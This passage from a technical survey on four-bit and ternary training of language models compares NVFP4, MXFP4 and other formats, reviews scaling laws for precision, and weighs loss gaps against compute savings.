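Taghian and colleagues do not consider the difference between HiFloat4 and NVFP4 larger than the noise. They put more weight on how much each format depends on remedies. On the 1-billion-parameter model, HiFloat4 reached a gap of 1.55% with no remedies, while NVFP4 diverged whenever they left out its tensor-wide scale. That test is harsh on NVFP4, because the tensor-wide scale is a standard part of the format. They also found that remedies do not carry over between formats. Stochastic rounding helped NVFP4 slightly once the tensor-wide scale was in place, but made HiFloat4 much worse.

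Hu and colleagues compared ordinary NVFP4 with UE5M3, their wider-range format for block scales, on an 8-billion-parameter model. With NVIDIA's standard NVFP4 recipe, the final loss on held-out text was 2.1% higher than with BF16. With UE5M3 scales and the same safeguards, the gap was 1.1%. With their simpler recipe, which drops the Hadamard transforms and no longer keeps the final layers in BF16, it was 1.9%. They ran each version once and emulated UE5M3 in software.

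They also removed those two safeguards from ordinary NVFP4. After the first 2,500 steps, that run had 205 losses above 3, while the other runs' losses fell smoothly toward 2.3. Its final loss was 7.7% above BF16's. The simpler UE5M3 recipe had no such spikes, so the safeguards are not essential to every four-bit format. The wider scales may not fully explain the difference, because the two runs also differed in how often they updated the tensor-wide scale and in how they added up products.

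### The compute cost of a loss gap

In the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, closing a gap g requires compute to grow by a factor of

(1 + g)^(1/0.050) = (1 + g)²⁰.

A gap of 0.4% then costs 8% more compute, against 22% for a gap of 1%.

NVIDIA's comparison of MXFP4 and NVFP4 provides a check on these figures. NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens in each format, and the loss was about 2.5% higher than BF16's with MXFP4 and about 1.5% higher with NVFP4. MXFP4 needed 1.36 trillion tokens to match NVFP4's loss at 1 trillion. Closing a loss gap of about 1% therefore took 36% more tokens, which corresponds to an exponent of about −0.032.

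| Loss gap | Extra compute, using the fit by Kaplan and colleagues | Extra compute, using NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 8% | 13% |
| 1% | 22% | 37% |
| 1.5% | 35% | 60% |

The second estimate is higher partly because NVIDIA added only tokens, whereas the fit assumes that developers also enlarge the model as compute grows. It is also rougher because it is calculated from only two rounded gaps.

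Either way, small loss gaps matter when the speedup is modest. *Dory1.0-4B* reports that NVFP4 made its training about 20% faster than BF16. Under the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, a gap of 0.9% would cancel that speedup. A late switch to higher precision therefore looks worthwhile. In the 12-billion-parameter run, doing 6% of the computation in BF16 cut the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%, so closing it would take about 10% more computation instead of 35%.

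Similar benchmark scores are weak evidence that a 1% gap in loss is harmless, because benchmarks may be too noisy to detect its effect on what a model can do, which is what developers care about. Four-bit training hardly lowers benchmark scores, and Super's late switch improved the loss without improving the scores. But when Agrusa and colleagues repeated the same recipe three times on their dense model, the lowest MMLU-Pro score was 9.8% below the highest. Their improved recipe scored 7% worse on that test than the older one, even though its loss was clearly lower.

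### Larger models or better recipes

The table lists NVFP4 runs in order of training length. Each row gives the gap for the best recipe in its source that uses NVFP4 throughout the run. Ultra's figure is the larger of the two final gaps from the branches that began before its second divergence.

| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Tokens | Baseline | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 8 billion | 50 billion | BF16 | 0.99% | Taghian and colleagues |
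| Nemotron-H 8B | 8 billion | 189 billion | BF16 | 2.1% | Hu and colleagues |
| Nemotron-H 8B | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% | Agrusa and colleagues |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 32 billion (3.2 billion) | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% | Agrusa and colleagues |
| Larger mixture of experts | (8 billion) | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.6% | *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* |
| 12B hybrid | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | just over 1.5% | *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* |
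| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion (55 billion) | 10 trillion | BF16 branch | 0.34% | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |

NVIDIA argues that the gap shrinks as models grow, and its results fit that pattern. *Stable FP4 Training via Transposition-Invariant Block Quantization* (2026) reports the same trend, with gaps of about 1% on its two largest models (7 and 30 billion parameters).

The trend is plausible, but these runs do not isolate the effect of size. In the tests by Agrusa and colleagues, the dense model uses more parameters per token than Nano but has the larger gap. Nano has more parameters in total, so whether the trend holds may depend on whether size means total parameters or parameters used per token. The larger mixture of experts may also have a smaller gap partly because it was trained for less time relative to its size. After 1 trillion tokens, it has processed only 125 tokens for each parameter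 it uses, compared with about 310 for Nano. Ultra's figure, the lowest in the table, comes from a branch.

The evidence for better recipes is stronger because researchers can hold the model and data fixed. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* compared several four-bit methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after 160 billion tokens. When every block used four-bit precision, the gap was 2.11% with MXFP4 and 1.34% with NVFP4. It fell to 0.87% when the last four blocks stayed in BF16. These figures come from a single batch at the end of each run, but the range is wide.

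The choice of four-bit format still matters in larger models. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining*, trace part of the loss gap to the uneven spacing of FP4 values. Values between 1.75 and 2.5 round to 2, but the midpoint of that range is 2.125, so they shrink on average. This shrinkage compounds from layer to layer. An evenly spaced four-bit format avoids the bias, and it gave a smaller loss gap than the standard format in models with 1.5, 7.9 and 124 billion parameters.

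More training may not close the gap either. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) splits the loss into a part that depends only on model size and forward-pass rounding, and a part that depends on how well training has gone. More steps can reduce only the second part. This fits NVIDIA's finding that a more precise forward pass removed most of the gap in its 12-billion-parameter model.

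### Parts that still run above four bits

All of NVIDIA's large NVFP4 models are mixtures of precisions. Super's layers use the following exceptions:

| Part of Super | Format | NVIDIA's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Final 15% of the network | BF16 | Stability at scale |
| Attention projections | BF16 | The model has few attention layers, so their accuracy matters |
| Output projections of the Mamba layers, which replace most attention layers | MXFP8 | In NVFP4, up to 40% of the values became zero in tests on Nano |
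| Projections that compress activations for the experts | BF16 | Almost no effect on speed |
| Layers that predict several tokens ahead | BF16 | To preserve that ability |
| Embeddings | BF16 | None stated |

More components stay in higher precision outside these layers. In the 12-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA kept the output layer, normalization layers and attention multiplications in BF16 or FP32, and the master weights, accumulated gradients and optimizer state in FP32. Taghian and colleagues used four bits for every linear layer except the embedding and output layers, but this covered only 77% of the computation in Llama3-8B.

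Some developers have kept fewer layers in higher precision, but they may then need higher precision at some stage of training. The Dory training run, which didn't keep the first or last layers in higher precision, switched to BF16 for almost the whole learning-rate decay. The decay ran from 4.5 to 6 trillion tokens, so about a quarter of the training was in 16 bits.

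## How many bits are worth using

The best precision is the one that reaches a given loss at the lowest cost. Cheaper arithmetic lets a developer train a larger model or use more text for the same money, which may lower the loss by more than rounding raised it. A loss gap alone therefore does not show whether four bits are a good choice.

### The 2024 precision law

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) looked for that precision in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, the paper that Dettmers saw as evidence that quantization had reached its limits. They trained 465 small models and started from a standard formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

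L = A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The other constants come from fitting the formula to the runs. Kumar and colleagues then treated rounding as a loss of parameters. A model with P-bit weights behaves like a smaller full-precision model, whose size is the effective parameter count:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

The constant γ measures how sensitive the weights are to rounding. Its fitted value is 2.67, so each extra bit removes about 31% of the remaining shortfall. Rounding the activations adds a similar factor, as does rounding the keys and values that attention computes for each earlier token. If all three use the same precision P, the effective parameter count is roughly N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³, where γ is now an average.

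For the cost, they assumed that an operation becomes cheaper in proportion to its bits:

C = 6/16 × N × D × P

At 16 bits, training compute is the usual 6 × N × D. If f is the effective share of the parameters, N_eff ÷ N, then compute is proportional to N_eff × D × P ÷ f, while the loss depends only on N_eff and D. For any target loss, the precision with the lowest P ÷ f needs the least compute, so the best precision in this law does not depend on the compute budget.

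The full fit also gives each factor an offset n, so the factor becomes 1 − e^(n − P/γ). The appendix leaves the sign of n unclear, but the sign used here reproduces the optimum the paper reports. At 4 bits, the factors are 0.70 for weights, 0.33 for activations and 0.83 for keys and values, which multiply to 0.19. The table compares models that reach the same loss on the same text.

| Bits | Effective share of parameters | Model size needed | Training cost |
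|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 5.2 | 1.30 |
| 2 (weights only) | 0.36 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The last row covers only the weights because the other two factors turn negative at 2 bits. Kumar and colleagues found that runs with activations at 3 bits or fewer often diverged. Rounding the weights alone saves nothing in training because the multiplications still run in high precision.

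In 2024, Kumar and colleagues concluded that training in 7 to 8 bits was best at any compute budget, and that 16 bits were wasteful. They also warned that developers might have to stop lowering precision before going below 4 bits, because models would have to be more than four times larger to compensate. The 7-to-8-bit conclusion does not apply if a developer fixes the model size in advance. In that case, the best precision rises with the logarithm of compute, because higher precision is the only way to add effective parameters.

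These numbers depend heavily on the rounding method. Kumar and colleagues fitted the law to models with 30 to 220 million parameters, using integer formats and rounding only the forward pass. Each activation tensor had a single scale instead of one per block, so one outlier could make rounding coarser across the whole tensor. Without the activation factor, the effective share at 4 bits would be 0.58 instead of 0.19. Leaving out the offsets gives a share of about two thirds at 4 bits and moves the optimum to about 3.7 bits. Kumar and colleagues put more weight on the trends than on the fitted values, but they again found an optimum near 7 to 8 bits in floating-point models with up to 1.6 billion parameters.

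### A floating-point law with a limit on data

Chips train in floating point, where exponent and fraction bits do different jobs. *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that the formula of Kumar and colleagues fits such models poorly at very low precision. Its own law adds a penalty to the BF16 loss instead of shrinking the model:

penalty = (D^β ÷ N^α) × log₂(block size) ÷ [γ × (e + 0.5)^δ × (m + 0.5)^ν]

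Here e and m are the numbers of exponent and fraction bits, and γ, δ and ν are fitted constants. The fit uses models with 41 to 679 million parameters and also predicted the losses of models with up to 70 billion. Shrinking the blocks from 128 values to 16 cuts the penalty by 43%. Exponent bits help slightly more than fraction bits, and the best splits at 4, 8 and 16 bits are the existing E2M1, E4M3 and BF16 layouts.

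The penalty grows with the amount of text, while the ordinary data term, d ÷ D^β, shrinks. Once the two are equal, more text makes the model worse. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the law predicts that this critical data size is 1,730 trillion tokens in BF16, 27 trillion in FP8 and 0.4 trillion in FP4.

The FP4 figure looks too pessimistic for current recipes. Even if the critical size grew in proportion to the model, a 12-billion-parameter model would reach it at about 5 trillion tokens, where the penalty would equal all the improvement that more text could still bring. But NVIDIA's NVFP4 model of that size was within 1% of its FP8 counterpart at 8 trillion tokens. The law describes nearest rounding without NVIDIA's safeguards, such as stochastic rounding and Hadamard transforms.

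In this law, the best precision rises slowly with the compute budget, staying between 4 and 8 bits for budgets from 10²¹ to 10³¹ operations. That estimate assumes a saving that the experiments could not have delivered on current chips, which run faster only when both inputs to a multiplication have the same low precision. In the experiments, the weights were rounded in both passes, as were the activations used for the weight gradient, so every multiplication still had one high-precision input.

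### Better rounding moves the optimum to four bits

Better rounding can raise the effective share without adding bits. In *QuEST*, Panferov, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a Hadamard transform to make the weights and activations close to normally distributed, then chose the scale with the lowest expected squared error for such values, even though it clips the largest ones. In the backward pass, they discarded the gradients of transformed entries with large rounding errors, because those gradients are unreliable. They trained models with 30 to 800 million parameters, mostly on 100 tokens per parameter, and fitted an effective share for each integer precision. Dividing that share by the number of bits gives the effective parameters per bit.

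| Bits | Effective share | Share per bit, relative to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.02 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.3 |

The optimum is now 4 bits. In the fit by Kumar and colleagues, the value in the last column would be 0.8 for 4 bits, which is lower than the value for 16 bits.

However, *QuEST* optimizes how efficiently a finished model runs, and its backward pass stays in 16 bits. The forward pass is a third of the operations in training, so cutting its compute to a quarter still leaves 75% of the total. With an effective share of 0.70, the model has to be 1.43 times larger to reach the same loss, so training takes about 7% more compute than in 16 bits. Four-bit training can save compute only if the backward pass uses less too.

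Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Quartet*, moved both passes to MXFP4. They combined the forward rounding of QuEST with stochastic rounding in the backward pass, and fitted a law with two efficiency factors:

L = [A ÷ (N × eff_N)^α + B ÷ (D × eff_D)^β]^γ + E

The factor eff_N measures how much forward rounding reduces the model's effective size, and eff_D measures how much backward rounding reduces the effective amount of data. Quartet scored 0.64 and 0.94, while the strongest earlier four-bit method in the same comparison scored 0.50 and 0.15. For the backward pass, nearest rounding could give a lower loss in shorter runs, but stochastic rounding was better beyond about 400 tokens per parameter, where its lack of bias mattered more than its noise.

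Castro and colleagues treat FP8 as lossless. If FP4 runs twice as fast, a developer can train a model twice as large on the same amount of text in the same time. The effective parameter count becomes 2 × 0.64 = 1.28 times that of the FP8 model, and the effective amount of text becomes 0.94 times. This is worthwhile when text is plentiful and model size limits the loss. By this calculation, FP4 might have been the best choice for models like Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. That is a long extrapolation, because Castro and colleagues fitted the law to models with at most 200 million parameters. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, but mainly to check that training stayed stable.

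### Quantizers, chips and the break-even speed

If the developer can choose both the model size and the amount of text, the cost of reaching a given loss is proportional to

1 ÷ (speed × eff_N × eff_D).

Four bits therefore beat eight when the speedup outweighs the loss of efficiency. The table applies this rule to all three rounding methods. QuEST and Kumar et al. rounded only the forward pass, so their rows are calculated as if a four-bit backward pass were equally fast and caused no further loss of efficiency.

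| Rounding method | Efficiency at 4 bits relative to 8 | Speedup needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 0.23 | 4.3× |
| QuEST | 0.69 | 1.5× |
| Quartet (relative to FP8) | 0.60 | 1.7× |

Peak speed in FP4 is two to three times that in FP8, depending on the chip. Eight bits would be best on any of these chips with the rounding Kumar and colleagues used, but with the newer methods four bits are best on all of them, at least at peak speed. A chip that speeds up FP8 more than FP4 would move the optimum back toward eight bits, even if the rounding stayed the same.

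The margin is much smaller at measured speeds. Castro and colleagues trained a model's layers up to 1.8 times as fast as in FP8 on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. Multiplying that speedup by an efficiency of 0.60 leaves an advantage of at most about 8%, and less if parts of the run do not speed up.

The calculation also assumes that a larger model or more text can make up for any rounding error. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* disputes this and adds two terms to the Quartet formula for errors that remain at any scale, one for the forward pass and one for the backward pass. A small example from the paper shows how such an error can arise. Suppose a single weight θ has the loss (θ − 1/4)², and the forward pass rounds it to the nearest whole number. The best rounded value is 0, with a loss of 1/16. But the gradient at 0 pushes the underlying weight up until it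 rounds to 1, and the gradient at 1 pushes it back three times as hard. The rounded weight therefore spends a quarter of its time at 1, where the loss is 9/16. The average loss is 3/16, three times the loss at 0, and smaller steps or longer training don't lower it.

If such errors matter in real models, the best precision rises with the budget. Scaling up shrinks the rest of the loss but not the fixed part, so using extra bits to remove that part eventually becomes worthwhile. The new law predicted the losses of larger models and longer runs better than earlier laws did, with up to 11 times less squared error, but the largest model in the study had only 910 million parameters. NVIDIA found smaller relative gaps in larger models, which suggests that the error is not fixed, since a fixed error would make up a growing share of the loss as the loss fell.

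Results from the same study suggest that the backward pass should be moved to four bits first. In a 430-million-parameter model, using NVFP4 only in the forward pass raised the loss by at least 0.94%. Using it only in the backward pass raised the loss by 0.32% with the best method, even though that pass contains two thirds of the arithmetic.

### What theory predicts for simple models

The fitted laws differ on whether rounding shrinks the model, shrinks the data or adds a fixed error. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies a model simple enough to settle this with proofs. The model predicts a number from random mixtures of the input's features. The variance of the data falls as a power law from one direction to the next, so a few directions carry most of the signal. Training makes one pass over the data with SGD at a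 fixed learning rate, then averages the weights over the run. All rounding is unbiased.

Zhang and colleagues compared rounding error in integer and floating-point formats. In integer formats, the size of the error does not depend on the value, so it overwhelms the signal in the weak directions in the tail. The parameters that would have learned those directions become useless, which reduces the effective model size. In floating point, the error is roughly proportional to the value, so it shrinks as the signal does and the effective model size stays the same. Both kinds of error reduce the effective amount of data and add an error that does not go away. This could explain why Kumar and colleagues, who used integers, found a smaller effective model, while the floating-point law only adds a penalty.

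FP4 falls between the two cases because its values are evenly spaced up to 2, so it is unsurprising that Quartet still finds a lower effective parameter count in FP4. The proofs also have gaps. The cleanest results assume that rounding leaves the main directions of the data unchanged, and the lower bounds confirm that rounding reduces the effective amount of data and leaves a lasting error, but not that it reduces the effective model size. The simulations of floating-point rounding had a relative error variance of 0.001, far below the 0.0235 that stochastic rounding to NVFP4 causes.

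Wang and Mahoney (2026), in *Where, When, and How Many Bits?*, reach a more hopeful result for a similar model. Their network has a fixed, random linear layer followed by a linear layer trained by SGD on fresh data. They round the first layer's outputs stochastically, with independent rounding for the prediction in the forward pass and the gradient in the backward pass. All other arithmetic is exact, and the exponent has unlimited range. If the network's width and training time grow in the right proportion, the avoidable part of the error falls toward zero, even with a fixed number of bits in both passes.

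The independent rounding seems to explain much of the difference from Zhang and colleagues, who use the same rounded features in both passes. Suppose a feature's rounding error has a variance of 2% of its squared value. With shared rounding, the error is multiplied by itself in the gradient and makes the feature look 2% stronger than it is, so training settles on a weight about 2% too small. With independent rounding, the two errors average out. But independent rounding is not always better in practice. When Wang and Mahoney trained a small transformer with one fraction bit, sharing the rounded activations gave a lower loss than rounding them twice.

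Even without a floor, rounding can slow progress. The exponent a sets how fast the data's variance falls from one direction to the next, and b does the same for the part of the signal that the model has to learn. The table uses the values from the paper's simulations, a = 2 and b = 1.5, with a fixed number of bits and the best width and training time for each compute budget F.

| Where rounding happens | Avoidable error falls as | Compute needed to halve it |
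|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | F^(−1/6) | 64× |
| Forward pass only | F^(−1/6) | 64× |
| Backward pass only | F^(−1/7) | 128× |
| Both passes | F^(−1/8) | 256× |

These rates apply to very large compute budgets. At a smaller budget, the compute saved by low-precision arithmetic can outweigh a worse exponent. In one simulation, a network with a single fraction bit in the forward and backward passes ended with 9.7% less error than one with exact arithmetic on the same compute budget, because it could be wider and train for longer.

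A developer can almost restore the original exponent by adding bits as the network grows. With the same a and b, the backward pass needs one more bit each time the width grows 16-fold, and the two passes together need one more bit each time the width grows 4-fold. This agrees with the laws in which the best precision rises slowly with compute.

The table assumes that the finished model is an average of the weights over the whole run. If the model instead uses the last set of weights, forward rounding does more harm than backward rounding, which is closer to what NVIDIA and others see in language models. With a fixed learning rate, noisy gradients also give those last weights an error floor, even in exact arithmetic. Two other differences limit how well the theory applies to real four-bit training. Real recipes round to the nearest value in the forward pass, which can cause the lasting error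 in the one-weight example. Wang and Mahoney also measure the final error in exact arithmetic, while a four-bit model makes its predictions with rounded numbers.

### Whether four bits is a natural limit

The optimum of four bits depends on current methods and chips. Between 2024 and 2025, the estimate for small models fell from 7 or 8 bits to 4, mainly because researchers changed how they rounded numbers.

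The most efficient bit width could move again. In the *QuEST* fit, three bits give 82% as many effective parameters per bit as four. If speed rose in proportion as bits fell, three bits would match four once the effective share of parameters rose from 0.43 to 0.53. Two bits would need that share to rise from 0.16 to 0.35. Better rounding at four bits would raise both targets. Hardware is the more immediate obstacle. When *QuEST* appeared, chips supported low-precision multiplication only down to four bits, and running three-bit values at four-bit speed loses accuracy without making the arithmetic faster.

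Information theory limits how accurately a given number of bits can represent a value. For normally distributed values with a variance of 1, any code with b bits per value has a mean squared error of at least 4^(−b), which is 0.004 at four bits, 0.016 at three and 0.063 at two. The MXFP4 rounding in Quartet's forward pass has an error of 0.0135. An ideal three-bit code could nearly match that, but any two-bit code would have more than four times the error. Codes that approach the limit are too complex for fast multiplication, so practical formats will do worse. But the limit applies to copying given values, and a network can learn weights that suit a coarse format. Ternary models, whose weights take only three values, depend on this.

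The best evidence for a firmer barrier near four bits comes from Agrusa and colleagues' tests on Nano. When every layer used NVFP4, the loss gap grew throughout training with every backward method they tried. They suspect that some layers need values the format cannot represent, a problem that smaller rounding errors would not fix. The UE5M3 and Dory runs suggest that this barrier may not hold for every format and architecture.

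Better rounding at four bits can at most recover the efficiency lost at that precision. For Quartet, that would reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.60 = 1.7, or about 0.7 doublings. Recipes with a loss gap of 1% would gain less, a factor of roughly 1.2 to 1.4 based on the earlier estimates of the compute needed to close such a gap. Larger gains from precision would have to come from using four bits in more of the run, or from chips that make even smaller formats faster.

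## Training with one to three bits

Several teams have trained language models whose weights take only two or three values, compared with fifteen in FP4. They usually call them "1-bit" or "1.58-bit" models, but the label describes only the weights. A developer can use few bits to store a finished model, to run its forward pass, or to carry out the whole training step, and only the last makes all of training cheaper.

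A model can be stored with low-bit weights without being trained with them. In *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B*, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) converted weights in a finished 4-billion-parameter model to ternary values, which can only be −1, 0 or +1 times a scale, without retraining the model. The converted weights take 1.64 bits on average, and the file shrank from 8.29 to 3.96 GiB. Average accuracy over ten benchmark comparisons fell from 64.5% to 54.7%. By contrast, in *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch with ternary weights.

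| What uses few bits | Example | Low-precision numbers | Numbers in 16 or 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stored model | Qwen3-4B, converted by Malik and colleagues | Most weights (1.64 bits) | Activations, embeddings, output layer |
| The forward pass | BitNet b1.58 2B4T | Weights (ternary), activations (8 bits) | Master weights |
| The whole training step | NVIDIA's NVFP4 runs | Weights, activations and gradients in most layers (4 bits) | Master weights, optimizer state, sensitive layers |

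### A ternary training step

Ternary training is a form of quantization-aware training, which rounds the weights in the forward pass but keeps a higher-precision master copy of them. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Era of 1-bit LLMs*, introduced the version that BitNet b1.58 uses. A step works as follows:

1. The software calculates a scale γ for each weight matrix, which is the average magnitude of its master weights.
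2. It divides each master weight by γ, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and limits it to the range from −1 to 1.
3. The forward pass uses these ternary weights, multiplied by γ, and activations rounded to 8 bits.
4. The backward pass computes the gradient for the rounded weights.
5. The optimizer applies that gradient to the master weights, as if there had been no rounding.

The eight values from the FP4 example (1.2, −0.9, 0.62, 0.43, −0.31, 0.22, 0.13 and −0.08) have an average magnitude of 0.486. With that average as the scale, they become 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 0, 0 and 0, each multiplied by 0.486. Three values become zero, compared with five when the largest value sets the scale, but 1.2 shrinks to 0.486.

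The last step relies on an approximation, the straight-through estimator. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so the true gradient for a master weight is nearly always zero and the model would learn nothing from it. The estimator treats the function as if its slope were 1 everywhere. Suppose the updates raise the master weight of 0.22 by 0.001 per step. Its rounded value stays at zero for 23 steps, then jumps to 0.486 once the master weight passes half of γ. If the software kept only the ternary value, rounding would erase each of those small updates.

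Developers therefore have to keep the master copy for as long as training continues. For example, OpenBMB published *BitCPM-CANN-8B-unquantized*, which contains the full-precision weights of an 8-billion-parameter ternary model and code that rounds them in every forward pass, so that other developers can train the model further.

### From BitNet b1.58 to the largest ternary runs

The original BitNet had binary weights, −1 and +1, and BitNet b1.58 added 0 as a third value. In their 2024 paper, Ma and colleagues trained ternary and FP16 models on 100 billion tokens each and compared their perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The last column converts the perplexities to a relative loss gap.

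| Parameters | Perplexity, FP16 | Perplexity, ternary | Approximate loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 million | 12.33 | 12.87 | 1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.25 | 11.29 | 0.1% |
| 3 billion | 10.04 | 9.91 | −0.6% |

The negative gap is a reason for caution, because an FP16 network can represent any ternary network almost exactly. The lower ternary loss probably means that the training settings suited the ternary model better. For its 70-billion-parameter version, the paper reports only speed, memory and energy use. *TernaryLM* (Nargund and Shukla, 2026) lists BitNet b1.58 as trained at up to 70 billion parameters, but those figures do not support that claim.

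*Spectra* (2024) presented nine ternary models with 99 million to 3.9 billion parameters, all trained from scratch. *Spectra 1.1* (2025) extended the training to 1.2 trillion tokens and found that more text lowered the loss further than more parameters did.

BitNet b1.58 2B4T seems to be the largest native ternary run with a published token count. The model has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10²² operations. Nemotron 3 Ultra's four-bit run took nearly 140 times as many. Ma and colleagues report an average benchmark score of 54.2 for their model, against 55.2 for Qwen2.5 1.5B, the strongest of five full-precision models of similar size. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens, so this is a good result for the ternary model. But the models differ in size, data and training method, and without the same model trained in BF16, we can't measure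 a loss gap to compare with those of the NVFP4 runs.

Two newer models are larger than BitNet, but neither model card gives the number of training tokens. OpenBMB's *BitCPM-CANN-3B* belongs to a family with up to 8 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model would have used more training compute than BitNet if it trained on more than 1 trillion tokens. DeepGrove's *Maple-Preview* (2026) has 20 billion parameters, about 1 billion of which are used for each token.

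Parameter count alone can be misleading. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey, 2026) examined 29 ternary models. The largest, with 235 billion parameters, is a finished Qwen3 model that other researchers later converted to ternary.

### One to four bits in the same memory

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoQ*, compared weights with one, 1.58 (ternary), two, three and four bits to find which precision gives the best accuracy for a given amount of memory. Their models had 125 million to 3 billion parameters. One-bit weights were clearly worse. Ternary, two-bit and three-bit weights were about equal, and often better than four-bit ones. Liu and colleagues favor two bits in practice because ternary and three-bit values are awkward for hardware.

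This result depends largely on choosing a suitable rounding rule for each precision. A two-bit format that includes zero has levels such as −2, −1, 0 and 1, with only one positive value. Liu and colleagues found that the balanced levels −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which exclude zero, work better. At three and four bits, where one missing level matters less, including zero was slightly better. They also let training adjust the scale instead of calculating it from the weights. Applying the usual four-bit rule to two or three bits made accuracy collapse.

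Liu and colleagues also found a change in behavior between two and three bits. When they continued training a full-precision model with rounded weights, the three-bit and four-bit weights changed by only 10 to 20%, and the model recovered nearly all of its accuracy after about 10 billion tokens. At two bits and below, the weights changed by about 40%, and accuracy leveled off after about 30 billion tokens without recovering fully. They interpret the larger change as the model rebuilding its internal representations instead of compensating for small errors.

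QuEST, which put the optimum at four bits, also rounded the activations to the same precision as the weights, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Comparing models at equal memory also favors low precision, but this advantage does not carry over to training. One gigabyte holds 2 billion four-bit weights or 4 billion two-bit weights. The two-bit model may be more accurate, but it takes twice as many operations per training token.

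### How long to train in full precision

Liu and colleagues also tested when to start rounding. They gave a 125-million-parameter model a budget of 100 billion tokens and split it between full-precision training and a final stage with rounded weights. At almost every bit width, accuracy was highest when about 90% of the tokens went to full-precision training. This beat both training with rounded weights from the start and rounding only after training. *MiniCPM4* (2025) gives similar advice. Its ternary models, one of which started from a full-precision model, needed only 10% of the tokens used for BitNet's 2-billion-parameter model, though that figure appears to exclude the tokens used to train the starting model.

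Dremov, Grangier and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training*, dispute the fixed 10%. A stage that is too short does not let the model adapt to rounding, while one that is too long exposes it to more of the straight-through estimator's biased gradients. They found that the best share for the low-bit stage depends on the number of training tokens per byte of weights:

S = D ÷ (N × bits ÷ 8)

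Their fitted formula simplifies to

low-bit share = e^(−6.73 ÷ ln S).

For a model with 1 billion parameters, it gives these shares:

| Training tokens | 4 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 16% | 22% | 27% |
| 100 billion | 28% | 33% | 37% |
| 1 trillion | 41% | 44% | 47% |

The formula misses the observed optimum by 9 percentage points on average, which is too little to explain its disagreement with ParetoQ. For ParetoQ's own test, the formula gives 40 to 45% instead of 10%. The choice of split matters most at the lowest precision. Dremov and colleagues estimate that, in the extreme case, a one-bit model with the best split needs about half as much compute to reach the same loss as one with the fixed 10% split. At six bits the difference is small.

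They also fitted a law for the final loss to 757 experiments on models with 86 to 759 million parameters, and checked the predicted shares at 2.2 billion parameters. Like the law in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, theirs includes an error that scaling up cannot remove, but the tested models are too small to show whether this error persists in large ones.

### Small controlled comparisons

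Some of the best-controlled experiments use tiny models. In *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict*, Veldanda (2026) ran 98 experiments, most with three random seeds per setting, on a laptop with models of about 60,000 parameters. In three transformers of different shapes, ternary weights raised the loss by about 20% after 16 million bytes of text, but by 5 to 9% after 130 million bytes. In a recurrent model, they raised it by 25% at first and 28% later. The architectures are not quite comparable, because the transformers kept 11 to 22% of their parameters in full precision and the recurrent model kept under 2%.

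Veldanda also tested a split of 90% full precision and 10% ternary. This schedule outperformed ternary training from the start, but only when the learning rate in the ternary stage was about ten times the earlier peak. With a conventional fine-tuning rate, the same schedule was 15.3% worse. Different learning rates might therefore explain some of the disagreement over the best split. Veldanda did not tune the rate for the runs that were ternary throughout, and doing so could reverse this result.

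Nargund and Shukla trained a model with 132 million parameters on 12.9 million tokens, with ternary weights everywhere except the embeddings and the output layer, which stayed in FP32. Its perplexity on held-out text was 58.4, against 28.3 for the FP32 version, so its loss was about 22% higher. The FP32 version did better even though, as they point out, it overfitted heavily and the ternary one barely did. The experiment used about a tenth of a token per parameter, far less than normal pretraining.

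### The information a weight can hold

A ternary weight, which has three possible values, can hold at most log₂ 3, or about 1.585, bits of information. A ternary model with 2 billion parameters can therefore store at most about 0.4 GB of information in those weights, plus whatever its higher-precision parts hold. Adding parameters raises this limit, but training for longer does not.

Real ternary models hold slightly less information per weight, because zeros are more common than the other two values. Georganas and colleagues found that 42% of the weights in BitNet b1.58 2B4T are zero. If positive and negative weights are equally common and all weights are independent, each weight holds about 1.56 bits. Under the same assumptions, the model with the most zeros (51.5%) holds 1.48 bits per weight. Their storage format takes advantage of the zeros by using one bit to mark whether a weight is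 zero and adding a second bit for the sign only if it isn't.

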